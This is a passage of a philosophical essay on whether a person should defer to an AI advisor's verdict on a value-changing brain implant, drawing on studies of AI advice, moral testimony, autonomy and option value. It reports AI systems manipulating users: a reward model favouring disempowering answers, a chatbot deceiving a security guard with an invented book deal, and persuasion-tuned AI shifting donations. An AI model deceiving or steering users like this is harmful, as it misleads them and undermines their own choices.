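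Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this concern when they tested a model of the kind that companies use to score answers during training. It sometimes gave higher scores to responses with a greater potential to disempower the user, even though its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They add that such training mostly captures what people prefer in the short term, and that users might also like to defer.

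Ana could have begun to change long before anyone mentioned an implant. If the system has spent three years praising efficiency and suggesting that she skip rehearsals when she is tired, it may have weakened her attachment to the quartet. Its advice would then have helped make its prediction that she could do without music more accurate.

### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk to the AI model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

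The researchers also had AI models rate how consequential the recommended actions were, how hard they would be to reverse, and how long they would take. They combined the ratings into a single measure of the stakes and found no clear relationship between it and whether people followed the advice. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. The researchers didn't vary the stakes experimentally, so this doesn't prove that people ignore them.

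The conversations about problems lowered well-being slightly at first, and after two to three weeks there was no difference between those people and the people who had talked about hobbies. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People therefore readily followed advice that had no measurable benefit over chatting about a hobby. That doesn't mean the advice was bad, since a few weeks may be too short for career advice to help.

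By contrast, advice had no detectable effect on behaviour in the lottery study by Maier and colleagues. Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI system, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. This may be because an advisor who endorses your plans gives you no reason to change them. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on what people said they had done, which may include things they would have done anyway, whereas Maier and colleagues recorded a decision about real money.

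AI did change donations when researchers instructed it to. In the last of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system by 21.3 pence. So people may be fairly safe from an advisor whose only goal is to be agreeable, but much less safe from one instructed to get a particular result.

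The effects of persuasion also faded. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This is reassuring about opinions, which people can revise later. But if Ana has the operation in the week after a persuasive conversation, she will still have the implant when the effect has worn off.

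None of these experiments involved anything like a permanent implant, and people would presumably think harder about brain surgery than about a laptop. Park and colleagues found some signs of such caution. In hypothetical tasks, participants rejected all the AI advisors in only 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. But there is reason to expect Ana's system to have more influence than the systems in these experiments. Giving GPT-4o a few questionnaire answers about the user raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and Ana's system has years of information about her.

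Premise 3 therefore seems true of the system's forecasts of surgical outcomes but doubtful of its judgments about what is good for her. She can establish that the forecasts are accurate. She has much less evidence that the judgments are sound, and the experiments suggest that she might feel just as confident in the system if they weren't.

### Checks Ana could run

Ana could ask several AI systems whose makers have different interests, including at least one with no connection to the implant business. She should describe the case neutrally and not say which answer she expects, since the lottery study suggests that an AI system may adjust its advice to the person asking. A friend could also ask on behalf of an unnamed cellist. If the recommendation changes when the system doesn't know who is asking or what she is inclined to do, she should find out whether the system is responding to relevant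 facts about her or only to her mood.

She could also ask for the best case against the implant, preferably from a different system. If it convinces her as much as the case for the implant did, she has learned how easily these systems can persuade her. Short answers would help, because AI systems lost much of their persuasive advantage when researchers limited the length and speed of their answers. She might ask each system for its three most important claims, with sources, and check them before reading more.

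Some predictions can be scored before she has to decide. Ana could ask the system for probabilities about the musicians who are having the operation this spring, such as whether each will still be playing in six months and whether each will say that they miss it. She should write the probabilities down at once. A common way to score them is to take the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the differences and average them. Lower scores are better. If the system gives a probability of 0.9 to ten predictions and only six come true, its score is:

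(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

Someone who knew nothing and always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. A poor score would be a good reason to stop relying on the system's forecasts about musicians. A good score would support those forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the musicians' new lives were better, and regrets may take longer than six months to appear. She would learn more about her own reaction from a reversible trial, if one were available.

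Finally, Ana could talk to people who knew her before she began consulting the system. They can tell her whether its description of her sounds right and whether her views have moved towards its recommendations over the years. Her old letters and diaries could also help, since nobody's memory is perfect and the other members of the quartet have their own reasons to want her to stay. Suppose she once thought such an implant would be a terrible loss and now favors it. If she can point to something she learned, the change may be an improvement. If she and her friends can point only to three years of conversations with the advisor that now recommends it, she shouldn't treat her agreement as independent support for its advice.

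## What is lost by acting on a verdict one does not understand

Suppose Ana knows the system is right that life with the implant would be better for her, but she cannot see why it would be better. Premise 4 of the argument for deferring is that she loses nothing important by acting on the verdict anyway.

The system's verdict compares two lives, while premise 4 is about how Ana comes to choose between them, so a correct verdict doesn't settle whether premise 4 is true. Suppose life without the implant is worth 60 to her, and life with it would be worth 75 if she chose it because she saw what was good about it. If choosing it without seeing this lowers its value to 70, premise 4 is false, but she should still have the operation. If it lowers the value to 55, she should refuse. So it matters what the loss consists of and how large it is.

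### Google Morals

Philosophers have discussed this kind of loss mostly in connection with moral questions. Robert Howell, who happily lets Google Maps guide him around New York, imagines an app called Google Morals that could tell him whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. Relying on it seems wrong to him, although he finds it hard to say why. Andow (2019), in *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, quotes the case and lists about ten explanations that philosophers have considered.

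Several of them are about reliability. Moral experts may be rare or hard to identify, people may lie about their moral views, and thoughtful people disagree. These concerns don't matter if Ana already knows that the system is right, but they may still account for part of the intuition. In an earlier survey, Andow found that people think it much less legitimate to take someone's word that a painting is beautiful than that it is large or cost $14 million. When he asked whether such beliefs count as knowledge, the gap was wider among people who thought that others disagree or pretend more about beauty than about size. The 2019 study found that people also treat moral testimony differently from testimony about plain facts.

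The remaining explanations are about what a person lacks even when she has the right answer. Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend says so, without thinking the arguments through. Hills holds that we should seek not only true beliefs but also moral understanding, which Eleanor lacks. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, describe Karen, whose only reason for believing that euthanasia is sometimes permissible is that her partner thinks so. To understand why, she would have to be able to say what makes those cases permissible and how they differ from the others. Hills thinks understanding matters for how we act, because an ideally good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. On this view, if Eleanor gives up meat only on her friend's word, her action has less moral worth.

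Howell's own explanation is about character. A kind person notices that a remark would hurt someone and doesn't want to make it. Someone who has to look up whether the remark is unkind may behave just as well, but she lacks something we admire in kind people, and looking it up won't give it to her.

A person can know the answer and still suffer these losses. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, argues that people can gain moral knowledge from what others tell them, even if the worry about deference has some merit. She also argues that wanting to be moral is not enough. In her example, Dawn was raised to believe that lying is always wrong. When an angry man asks whether Dawn's friend is hiding in her house, she says yes, and the man beats the friend up. Harman thinks Dawn is to blame, even though she sincerely believed she did right, because she cared too little about protecting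 her friend.

David Enoch's defence of deference also starts from caring about other people. Suppose a manager choosing whom to lay off knows from past rounds that about 30 in 100 of her choices are unfair, compared with 10 in 100 of a colleague's. If she uses her own judgement so that she can understand what she is doing, about 20 more people in every 100 will be treated unfairly. Enoch can grant that she would be a better person if she saw for herself what was fair. But until she does, caring about her staff gives her a strong reason to follow the colleague. Paulina Sliwa also defends deference, concluding that relying on moral testimony is no more problematic than relying on any other kind.

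Lee and colleagues explore a position in between. Suppose you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, and nine equally competent friends all get £17.99. It would be strange if you stayed just as sure of your answer. Similarly, someone who is convinced that eating meat is fine might become unsure on hearing that a sensible friend disagrees. She has not adopted a new moral belief that she doesn't understand, so the objection from understanding doesn't apply to her. This is less useful to Ana, who can suspend judgement about the implant but must still either have the operation or not.

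### From duties to one's own life

Enoch's argument loses much of its force when applied to Ana. The manager cannot reasonably tell the people she laid off that she preferred to work things out for herself, because they were the ones harmed by that preference. If Ana refuses a change that would have been good for her, the harm falls mainly on her. People may take risks with their own welfare that they may not take with anyone else's, and they do so for lesser things than understanding their own lives. But there is a limit to how much welfare it is wise to give up for understanding. Someone who refused a change that would have given her ten good years, because she couldn't follow the reasons for it, would be choosing badly.

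Hills's argument about moral worth also doesn't apply well to Ana's choice, because nobody earns moral credit for choosing the right implant, whatever their reasons. Understanding why the implant is good for her would still be useful, because she will have many later choices to make about how to live with it. If she knew that it was good for her because it would let her take part in conversations she now loses track of, she would know to seek out conversations. But with her improved reasoning she could probably work that out after the operation.

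Some philosophers think moral judgements require feelings that nobody can acquire just by being told something. Something similar applies to Ana, who might accept that she would be better off without her interest in music and still dread losing it. This mismatch between her judgement and her feelings is unpleasant, but the operation would end it, whereas Eleanor might avoid meat for forty years without ever feeling that eating it was wrong.

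The remaining objection, about character, depends on which questions we choose as examples. A man who asked an app whether he loved his wife would seem to have something wrong with him, even if the app got it right. But Andow reports a suggestion by Groll and Decker that philosophers tend to compare moral questions that any competent adult should be able to answer with factual questions that we don't expect everyone to answer. Not knowing that cruelty is wrong reflects badly on a person in a way that not knowing the New York subway doesn't. We shouldn't expect every competent adult to know whether to exchange a love of music for a better mind, so Ana's need for help is little evidence against her character.

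### Deciding for oneself

The more serious worry is that by deferring, Ana would no longer shape her own life. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a moral right not to undergo transformative experiences, even when the change would make them better off. One of his examples is Samuel, a strong student of seventeen who could skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to do this, even if it were the smarter decision and would make him happier. Samuel became who he is partly through his own decisions, and Silver thinks he is entitled to stand by the result. Farbod Akhlaghi had earlier defended a matching right to make a transformative choice and discover who one will become.

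If there is such a right, nobody may force the implant on Ana, and she can refuse it without showing that refusal is best for her. But the argument for deferring doesn't involve force. Silver accepts that people may choose to change and often should. He adds that we might owe it to ourselves not to change capriciously, but Ana would hardly be doing that after a year spent checking her advisor's record. The right also depends on Ana having shaped the values she would be standing by, and her system may have been quietly influencing them for years.

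Patients routinely defer to surgeons without seeming any less autonomous. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe two conditions that most accounts of autonomy share. A person needs certain abilities, such as planning and self-control, and the values that move her must be her own. A woman who has her hip replaced meets both conditions. She wants to walk without pain, and she lets the surgeon decide how to achieve that. If Ana had the hand replaced because she wanted a stronger grip, she would be in much the same position. With the brain implant, she would rely on the advisor to tell her what to aim at as well as how to achieve it.

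Yet some patients leave that to the doctor too. A man offered one treatment that would give him more time and another that would give him more comfort may listen to the explanation and then ask his doctor to choose. If he has thought about whom to trust, this is his own decision, and it would be odd to respect every choice he makes except that one. Ana could likewise decide, based on her present values, that having a good life matters more to her than working out for herself what a good life is.

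Lang sees a limit to deference. He compares handing oneself over to a dictatorial AI advisor to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought a person could not do in the name of her own freedom. Lang thinks the limit holds even if there are objective facts about value and the AI knows them better than the user does. The comparison fits a person who lets the AI make all her future decisions, but it is less convincing for someone who defers once, on a question she has thought hard about, and still decides everything else herself.

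Deferring often can also weaken a person's own abilities. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students used an AI tool to help them review each other's work, then wrote shorter and more generic comments once it was removed. But a programmer who forgets how to write code unaided and gets more done with an AI assistant may have lost nothing she needs. Buijsman and colleagues think it is much worse to lose control over one's decisions and values. Deferring once is unlikely to do that to Ana, but a habit of deferring might leave her unable to judge when it is a good idea.

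Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* makes a broader case against deferring. It argues that people develop by struggling with decisions and learning from their mistakes, so someone who received only correct answers would never grow up. It rejects the objection that preferring to decide for oneself is just another bias, in favour of the process over the result, because a life is not a set of results. This argument is persuasive about a whole life of deference, but it is weaker for Ana's decision. She is already an adult and will never face this choice again, so the practice would do her little good.

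### Hard choices

All this assumes that one of the two lives is better for Ana, but on Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, it may be that neither is. Suppose Ana, in the milder version of her story, has studied both lives for months and can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, she could toss a coin, and an offer of €500 from the clinic towards her costs would settle the matter in favour of the implant. The offer plainly wouldn't settle it, so the lives aren't equally good.

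Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*. Such options are comparable and have broadly similar overall value, but the kinds of value they offer differ so much that neither is better and they are not equally good. In Villiger's example, someone must choose between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and a philosopher, which represents the value of pursuing truth.

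The €500 test doesn't prove that Ana's options are on a par. As Villiger notes, other philosophers explain hard choices by ignorance, by vagueness in words like "better", or by values that nobody can compare. If Ana is merely ignorant, the test would give the same result, because a small payment rarely decides the matter for someone who is very unsure. One life would then be better, and the system might know which. But if the choice would still be hard after she had learned everything relevant, there is no better option for the system to identify. An advisor that told her the implant was better would be wrong, however much it understood.

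In such a case, Chang thinks a person can *drift*, which means picking an option without committing to it. Or she can *commit* by putting her will behind some feature of an option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. The physician in Villiger's example might decide to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Medicine would then be better for her because she committed to it.

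Villiger thinks an AI system can help with this in two ways. Talking to it may lead Ana to think of a reason herself, or she may find one in what it writes and adopt it. Suppose it mentions that with a better memory she could finally write the history of her town, and she realises that she would like to be the person who did that. The commitment is then hers, even though the idea came from the system. If she had the operation just because the system told her to, its advice would have played the same role as a coin toss. Villiger supports this partly with the claim that language models don't think and so produce only text, not reasons. That claim is controversial, and he doesn't need it, because a friend does think and still can't commit for Ana.

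Villiger also warns that an AI system may mistake a hard choice for an easy one. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for you. If you commit to tennis, you will play it every week, as you would if you had always preferred it. If you drift instead, you may play tennis one week and football the next, as if you didn't care which you played. A system that learns from your behaviour therefore can't distinguish an option you already found better from one you made better by committing to it. He suggests that designers have systems look for signs of parity: the options differ in kind, neither is better in every respect that matters, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

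This also affects the main version of Ana's story. Perhaps at twenty she was equally well suited to several lives, and she committed to the cello. On Chang's view, this commitment gave her a reason to play that she wouldn't otherwise have had. A system that compared the two lives only by their contentment and achievement would leave this reason out.

### The illusion of opting

Ji worries that people may not notice that they are leaving such decisions to an AI system. One of his examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet a nonexistent agent and sign the contract. The guard printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

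The chatbot misled the guard with falsehoods, but Ji's "illusion of opting" can occur even when a system's forecasts are accurate. Like Paul, he thinks someone cannot learn from an estimate of her chances on a path what it will mean to become the person who takes it. If a system reports only the estimate, an open question about how to live can look like a comparison of known quantities. Ana might read that recipients rate their lives at 90, compare this with her own 60, and sign the form. She would have had options and felt no pressure, yet she might never have considered whether she wanted to live that way.

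According to Ji, AI advice in such cases weakens the ability to form, test and revise ideas about one's future. People acquire this ability with help from families, teachers and institutions, and some get far more help than others. A person with many trusted advisors can treat the system's recommendation as one opinion among several, but a lonelier person may have no other guide.

Ji argues for this with examples and philosophy, and doesn't measure how often it happens. Measuring it would also be hard, because if a person can feel free and have plenty of options while under the illusion, it isn't obvious what would show that she isn't under it. A fair test for Ana might be whether she can explain, in her own words and without the system's help, what she would be giving up and why someone like her might refuse. Many patients who follow their surgeon's advice would pass this test, because they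 know roughly what they are risking and what they hope to get.

Ji concludes that AI advice should meet three demands. Systems should disclose what they cannot know and which values their recommendations assume. Their advice should fit the user's circumstances, including how well she could cope with a mistake. And developers and institutions should keep alternatives visible before anyone commits, record the assumptions behind the advice, and help people whose choices turn out badly. Ana's system could meet the first two demands. The third would be harder to meet, since a company could compensate her for bad advice but couldn't give her back her love of music.

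### Three designs for an advisor

How much Ana would lose by relying on an advisor depends partly on what it is designed to do. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor that works out what the user's stated values imply, using far more information than any human expert could handle. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) expect that if such systems become possible, there will also be versions that advise on prudential questions, which concern the user's happiness, health or success.

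Ana would tell this advisor how much she cares about music, her friends and her work. In the main version of her story, it would probably advise her to refuse the implant, because she ranks music highly. In the milder version, its advice would depend on how much the music should count, and she is unsure of that. The advisor could still help by giving her an answer she dislikes. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a user who asks for strictly utilitarian advice, finds it too demanding, and realises that he doesn't accept utilitarianism in that form. If the advisor told Ana that her stated values favoured the implant, and she was dismayed, she might conclude that she had described them badly.

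Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant instead, which questions the user to help her think more carefully. It might ask Ana what she would do with a better memory, whether she would want her closest friend to have the implant, and whether she would miss the music or the people she plays it with. It would not recommend anything. This protects her from following a verdict she doesn't understand, but it also deprives her of the answer if the system knows it. A doctor who knew a drug would kill her patient, and only asked him how he felt about it, would be failing him. Lang also doubts that any assistant could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

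His own proposal, co-reasoning, gives the advisor more authority than an assistant that only supports the user but less than one that decides for her. Both must give reasons, and the advisor asks for more when the user's values change suddenly. If Ana announced one morning that she no longer cared about the cello, the system might remind her that she turned down a promotion last spring to keep her Thursdays free, and ask what had changed. She could ask why it thinks the implant would be good for her, and it would have to answer truthfully. It could also tell her that she seems to be facing a hard choice, but the decision would remain hers.

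For Ana, co-reasoning seems the best of the three, because she can hear the verdict and then keep discussing it. But it is demanding, because she must be able to argue with a system that knows more than she does and may be much better at arguing. Lang recognises that a user who thinks her advisor is smarter may accept false claims about herself, which can then come true because she believes them. He suggests that advisors exert as little influence as possible unless the user asks for more.

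The published guidelines of the large AI companies are closest to this last design. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, asks it to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. When a legal activity endangers only the user, it tells Claude to lean towards respecting her choice. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 says that its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them towards an agenda. Neither document forbids recommendations, so an advisor that followed them could still tell Ana that it favoured the implant. Both documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude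 risked replacing users' value judgements with its own.

### Reasons that only the changed mind could grasp

Co-reasoning requires that the advisor be able to explain its advice. Suppose Ana's system tells her there is an excellent reason to have the implant, but that she could understand the reason only with the implant. She then can't understand the reason before she decides.

Hills's argument may now count in favour of the operation. Eleanor could have thought about meat for herself but didn't bother, whereas Ana cannot understand the reason now and, if the system is right, will understand it once she has changed. If she would regret lacking that understanding, refusing the implant guarantees that she will never have it.

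But a reason can be out of reach in two ways. It may be too complicated, like a proof with more steps than Ana can keep in her head. Mathematicians accept some theorems because a computer has checked cases that no person could work through, and they don't feel they have betrayed themselves. Or the reason may appeal only to someone who no longer cares about what Ana cares about. If the main advantage claimed for the implant is that it frees her evenings from practising, Ana can understand that, but she loves practising, so she doesn't see it as an advantage.

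Even if the system can't explain the reason, it could tell Ana whether the reason would convince someone who had the improved memory and reasoning but still loved the cello as she does. Perhaps a few earlier recipients of the implant still want to play. If they say they now see why it was worth risking the music, Ana has testimony from people who can grasp the reason and still care about what she stands to lose. If the reason convinces only the recipients who lost interest, it probably depends on that loss. If so, she would be acting on someone else's values, even if the advisor knew everything else about her life and was right about how she would feel once she had them.

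In the first case, Ana would trust the system roughly as a patient trusts a surgeon. The aims would be her own, and she would have good grounds for thinking the implant served them, even though she wouldn't understand how. She would still lose something, since most people would like to know why they are changing their lives, but the loss seems small enough for a large benefit to outweigh.

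## What permanence adds to the decision

Premise 5 of the argument for deferring is that a permanent change requires nothing beyond the other four premises. Ana's reason was that a competent forecast covers the rest of her life, so it already includes the risk of regret and the fact that she cannot go back. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject the implant just because it is permanent. But the forecast only compares getting the implant now with never getting it, and Ana could also wait and decide next year.

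### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. If people leave it alone, they can still develop it later. If they will also learn over time how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because they can act on what they learn only if the wilderness is still there. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

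This extra value is option value, or "quasi-option value" in much of the economic literature. Suppose the implant is worth +100 to Ana with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and life as it is counts as 0. Having the operation now is worth:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

That is better than never having it. Now suppose that waiting a year would cost her 10 of the benefit, but would reveal which case is hers. She would then have the operation only if it was going to be good for her, so waiting is worth:

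0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54

Waiting is much better than acting now, although the implant and the probabilities are the same. But if she learns nothing during the year, she faces the same gamble with a smaller possible gain and an expected value of 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = 14, and she should have gone ahead at once.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In Ana's case, the information would save her from a 0.4 probability of losing 100, so it is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. The delay reduces her expected benefit by 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting remains the better choice until the delay reduces the benefit itself by about 67, because 0.6 × 67 is roughly 40.

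A year will rarely reveal everything. Suppose again that only 40% of the bad cases are failures of the surgery or the device. If waiting exposes those and no others, the probability of a bad result is still 0.24, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.24 × 100 = 30. This is still more than the 20 from acting now, but the advantage disappears once the delay reduces the value of a good result by about 27.

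The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to learn as a necessary part of the case for waiting, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Permanence therefore counts against acting now only if Ana would learn something useful by waiting, and it gives her no reason to refuse for ever. If the two lives she is choosing between are on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense, further facts wouldn't make either one better, so waiting for them would mostly waste time.

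Waiting also has to be possible. If the clinic will operate this month or never, refusing is as permanent as accepting, and Ana is back to comparing 20 with 0. She should check whether the deadline is real, since a clinic has an obvious interest in making people believe it is.

If Ana also leaves the timing to the system, overconfidence could lead it to undervalue waiting, even if it takes option value into account. If it gives the implant a 0.95 chance of being good for her, it will value having it now at 90 and waiting a year for full information at 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so it will recommend going ahead. But if Ana's doubts about the 0.95 bring her own probability down to 0.6, she should wait, partly to find out whether the system's confidence was justified.

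### What Ana could learn in a year

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which he calls "independent learning". Much of what Ana wants to know would reach her this way. She could see how the musicians who have the operation this spring are doing, and whether the earliest recipients are still content in their third year. She could score the system's predictions about them. A new model might come out that improves memory without affecting musical interests. She could also find out how much of her trouble with names and pension statements goes away if she keeps a proper notebook.

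She cannot find out by waiting what the implant would be like for her. She would learn that by having it, but by then it would be too late to help her decide. What she learned would be useful to the next cellist, which is a good reason for researchers to want volunteers. She also cannot learn from a year of other people's results how much weight to give the preferences of her later self, though she may think about that more clearly when nobody is hurrying her.

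The case for waiting is strong while the implant is new and results are coming in quickly. It would be weaker in twenty years, when thousands of musicians had lived with it and another year would add little to the records. Ana would also be older by then, with fewer years left to use a better memory.

### The reversal test

A defender of the implant may suspect that the argument for waiting is an excuse. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that much opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group,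 58.3% preferred the service they had, and 5.8% wanted the reliable one.

Their test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she believes the present level is better than any level near it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since most possible levels are not the best one, so she owes an explanation. If she has none, we should suspect status quo bias.

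Applied to intelligence, the test is awkward for opponents of enhancement. Hardly anyone would eat lead paint in order to become slightly less clever. Someone who also objects to becoming slightly cleverer therefore has to say why people happen to have the right amount of intelligence now. Bostrom and Ord consider four possible answers:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They reply that our surroundings have changed, and that evolution favours having descendants over living well.
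- Changing may be costly even if the new level is better, as it would be for the United States to go metric. But schools and tax codes have to adapt only once, while the benefits last.
- The change may be risky. It may also bring benefits that nobody can yet imagine, just as a tribe of *Australopithecus* could not have foreseen poetry.
- A great enough change may turn someone into a different person. Yet children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

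"The Reversal Test" adds a second version of its test, in which a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage, and people would surely be right to take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear by itself, which will leave people cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to add fresh poison to prevent this. But people would have ended up the same if they had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so they should have been willing to do that too.

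Ana wants a better memory, wouldn't want a worse one, and has no reason to think hers is ideal. If the implant did nothing else, reluctance to improve her memory would need some explaining. But her objection is about the music. She may want neither more nor less devotion to the cello than she has, and this need not be a coincidence or a bias, because she has been adjusting the place of music in her life for twenty years, whereas she never chose her memory.

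Bostrom and Ord discuss an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. They accept that the students may have grown fond of what they had, and that acting on that fondness needn't be irrational. They therefore concentrate on ethical judgements about consequences, where fondness doesn't justify preferring the status quo, although they say the reversal test can also help with personal decisions.

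The poison story is harder to adapt to Ana. Suppose she got the implant to make up for an illness that was damaging her memory, and then recovered. She would probably refuse to have the implant switched off, but by then she would have lost her interest in music, so the refusal would come from values the implant had given her. The story works for gene therapy because we assume people's values are the same at both stages.

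Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include the best. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believe, and that they missed a way of answering it.

Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" also leaves the option of waiting out of its treatment of risk. They hold that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. In the worked example, the expected gain is 60 and the expected loss is 40, so by this rule Ana has no reason to hold back, yet she does much better by waiting. This is a minor fault, because the paper asks whether enhancement would be good, not when a particular person should have it. But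 Ana could pass the reversal test, admit that a better memory would be an improvement, and still be right not to have the operation this year.

### Why we have not already evolved it

Bostrom later took the argument from evolution more seriously. In 2009 he and Anders Sandberg proposed an evolutionary heuristic, which is to ask of any suggested improvement to human beings why we haven't already evolved it. There are several good answers. Conditions may have changed, as they have for our taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce. Evolution may have favoured a trait that helped our ancestors to reproduce but does nothing for our happiness. Or evolution may have had no way of producing the improvement. If none of these answers fits, the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

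This replies directly to the reversal test by giving a reason why the present level of something might be the best one. It does not rule out a better memory. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but both drawbacks matter less now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. But forgetting may also do some good, for instance by clearing away details that would obscure a general lesson. A memory test a month after the operation would not detect the harm from losing that benefit. It might show up years later in how recipients work and get on with people, which is another reason for Ana to wait for the results.

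It is easy to explain why evolution didn't produce the artificial hand, since evolution can't build with titanium. The question is still useful because it makes Ana think about what her hand does besides grip things. It feels heat and texture, and it heals when cut. An artificial hand needs power, spare parts and somebody to supply them.

The heuristic doesn't help much with the question of Ana's music. People did not evolve to play in quartets, and a trait that is useless for survival could still be what Ana values most in her life.

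### Levitt's coin tosses

If people are too cautious about big changes, those who get a push should end up better off. Levitt (2016) tested this in *Heads or Tails* with a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, leave a partner or go back to school, and a simulated coin told them whether to make the change. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year and surveyed visitors two and six months after their toss.

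People did not always obey the coin, but on the questions that a separate group of people had rated as important, participants whose coin favoured a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make it. People who get heads differ from people who get tails only by chance, so comparing them is fairer than comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stay, who may differ in many ways.

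At six months, the participants told to change were happier by roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected their happiness only through their decisions, the whole difference must come from the extra 11% who changed because of it. The gain for those people is therefore the difference in happiness divided by the difference in behaviour:

0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

The standard error is 0.65, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4. At two months the estimated gain was only 0.55 points and may have been due to chance. Less important decisions, such as whether to grow a beard, had no clear effect on happiness at either time. In the published article (Levitt 2020), people told to change were also more likely to say they had decided correctly.

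This is unusually good evidence about a question that researchers can rarely study by experiment, but it has limits. Most participants came through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books, and all of them were willing to consult a coin about a life decision. Many didn't answer the later surveys. The calculation also fails if the coin affected people's happiness in some other way, for example if being told to stay put was discouraging in itself. The estimates for single questions are very rough, and the one for quitting a job, 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, is hard to believe.

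Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious, because someone who is truly undecided should do equally well on average whichever way the coin falls. But sensible waiting could produce part of the same pattern. A person who waits for more information may be less happy in the meantime than one who goes ahead, but make up for it later by avoiding a mistake. A survey after six months would record her lower happiness while she waited but not the later benefit.

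For Ana, the main difficulty is that most of these changes could be at least partly undone. Someone who leaves a job can look for another. The decisions that were hardest to undo showed no gain at six months. The estimate was −0.45 points for having a child (standard error 1.3) and −1.1 for getting a tattoo (standard error 1.5), which is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. The estimated gain also applies only to people who were close enough to undecided for a coin to sway them. In the milder version of her story, Ana may be one of them, and she might take the experiment as some encouragement to make changes she could reverse. In the main version she has a settled view, so she can learn little from the result.

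### Trying out a hand before losing one

Some patients have already faced something like Ana's decision about her hand. A bad motorcycle accident can leave a person with a paralysed arm and no feeling in it except constant pain. If every attempt to repair the nerves has failed, surgeons in Vienna can amputate the useless hand and fit an artificial one, which the patient controls with electrical signals from the muscles that still work. Oskar Aszmann and his colleagues described the first three patients in 2015.

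Before the amputation, patients could practise with a "hybrid" hand, an artificial hand that the team attached to the paralysed arm with a splint. They used muscle signals to open and close it, as they would afterwards. This practice has option value because the patient learns whether he can work the hand and whether it is useful to him while he can still change his mind.

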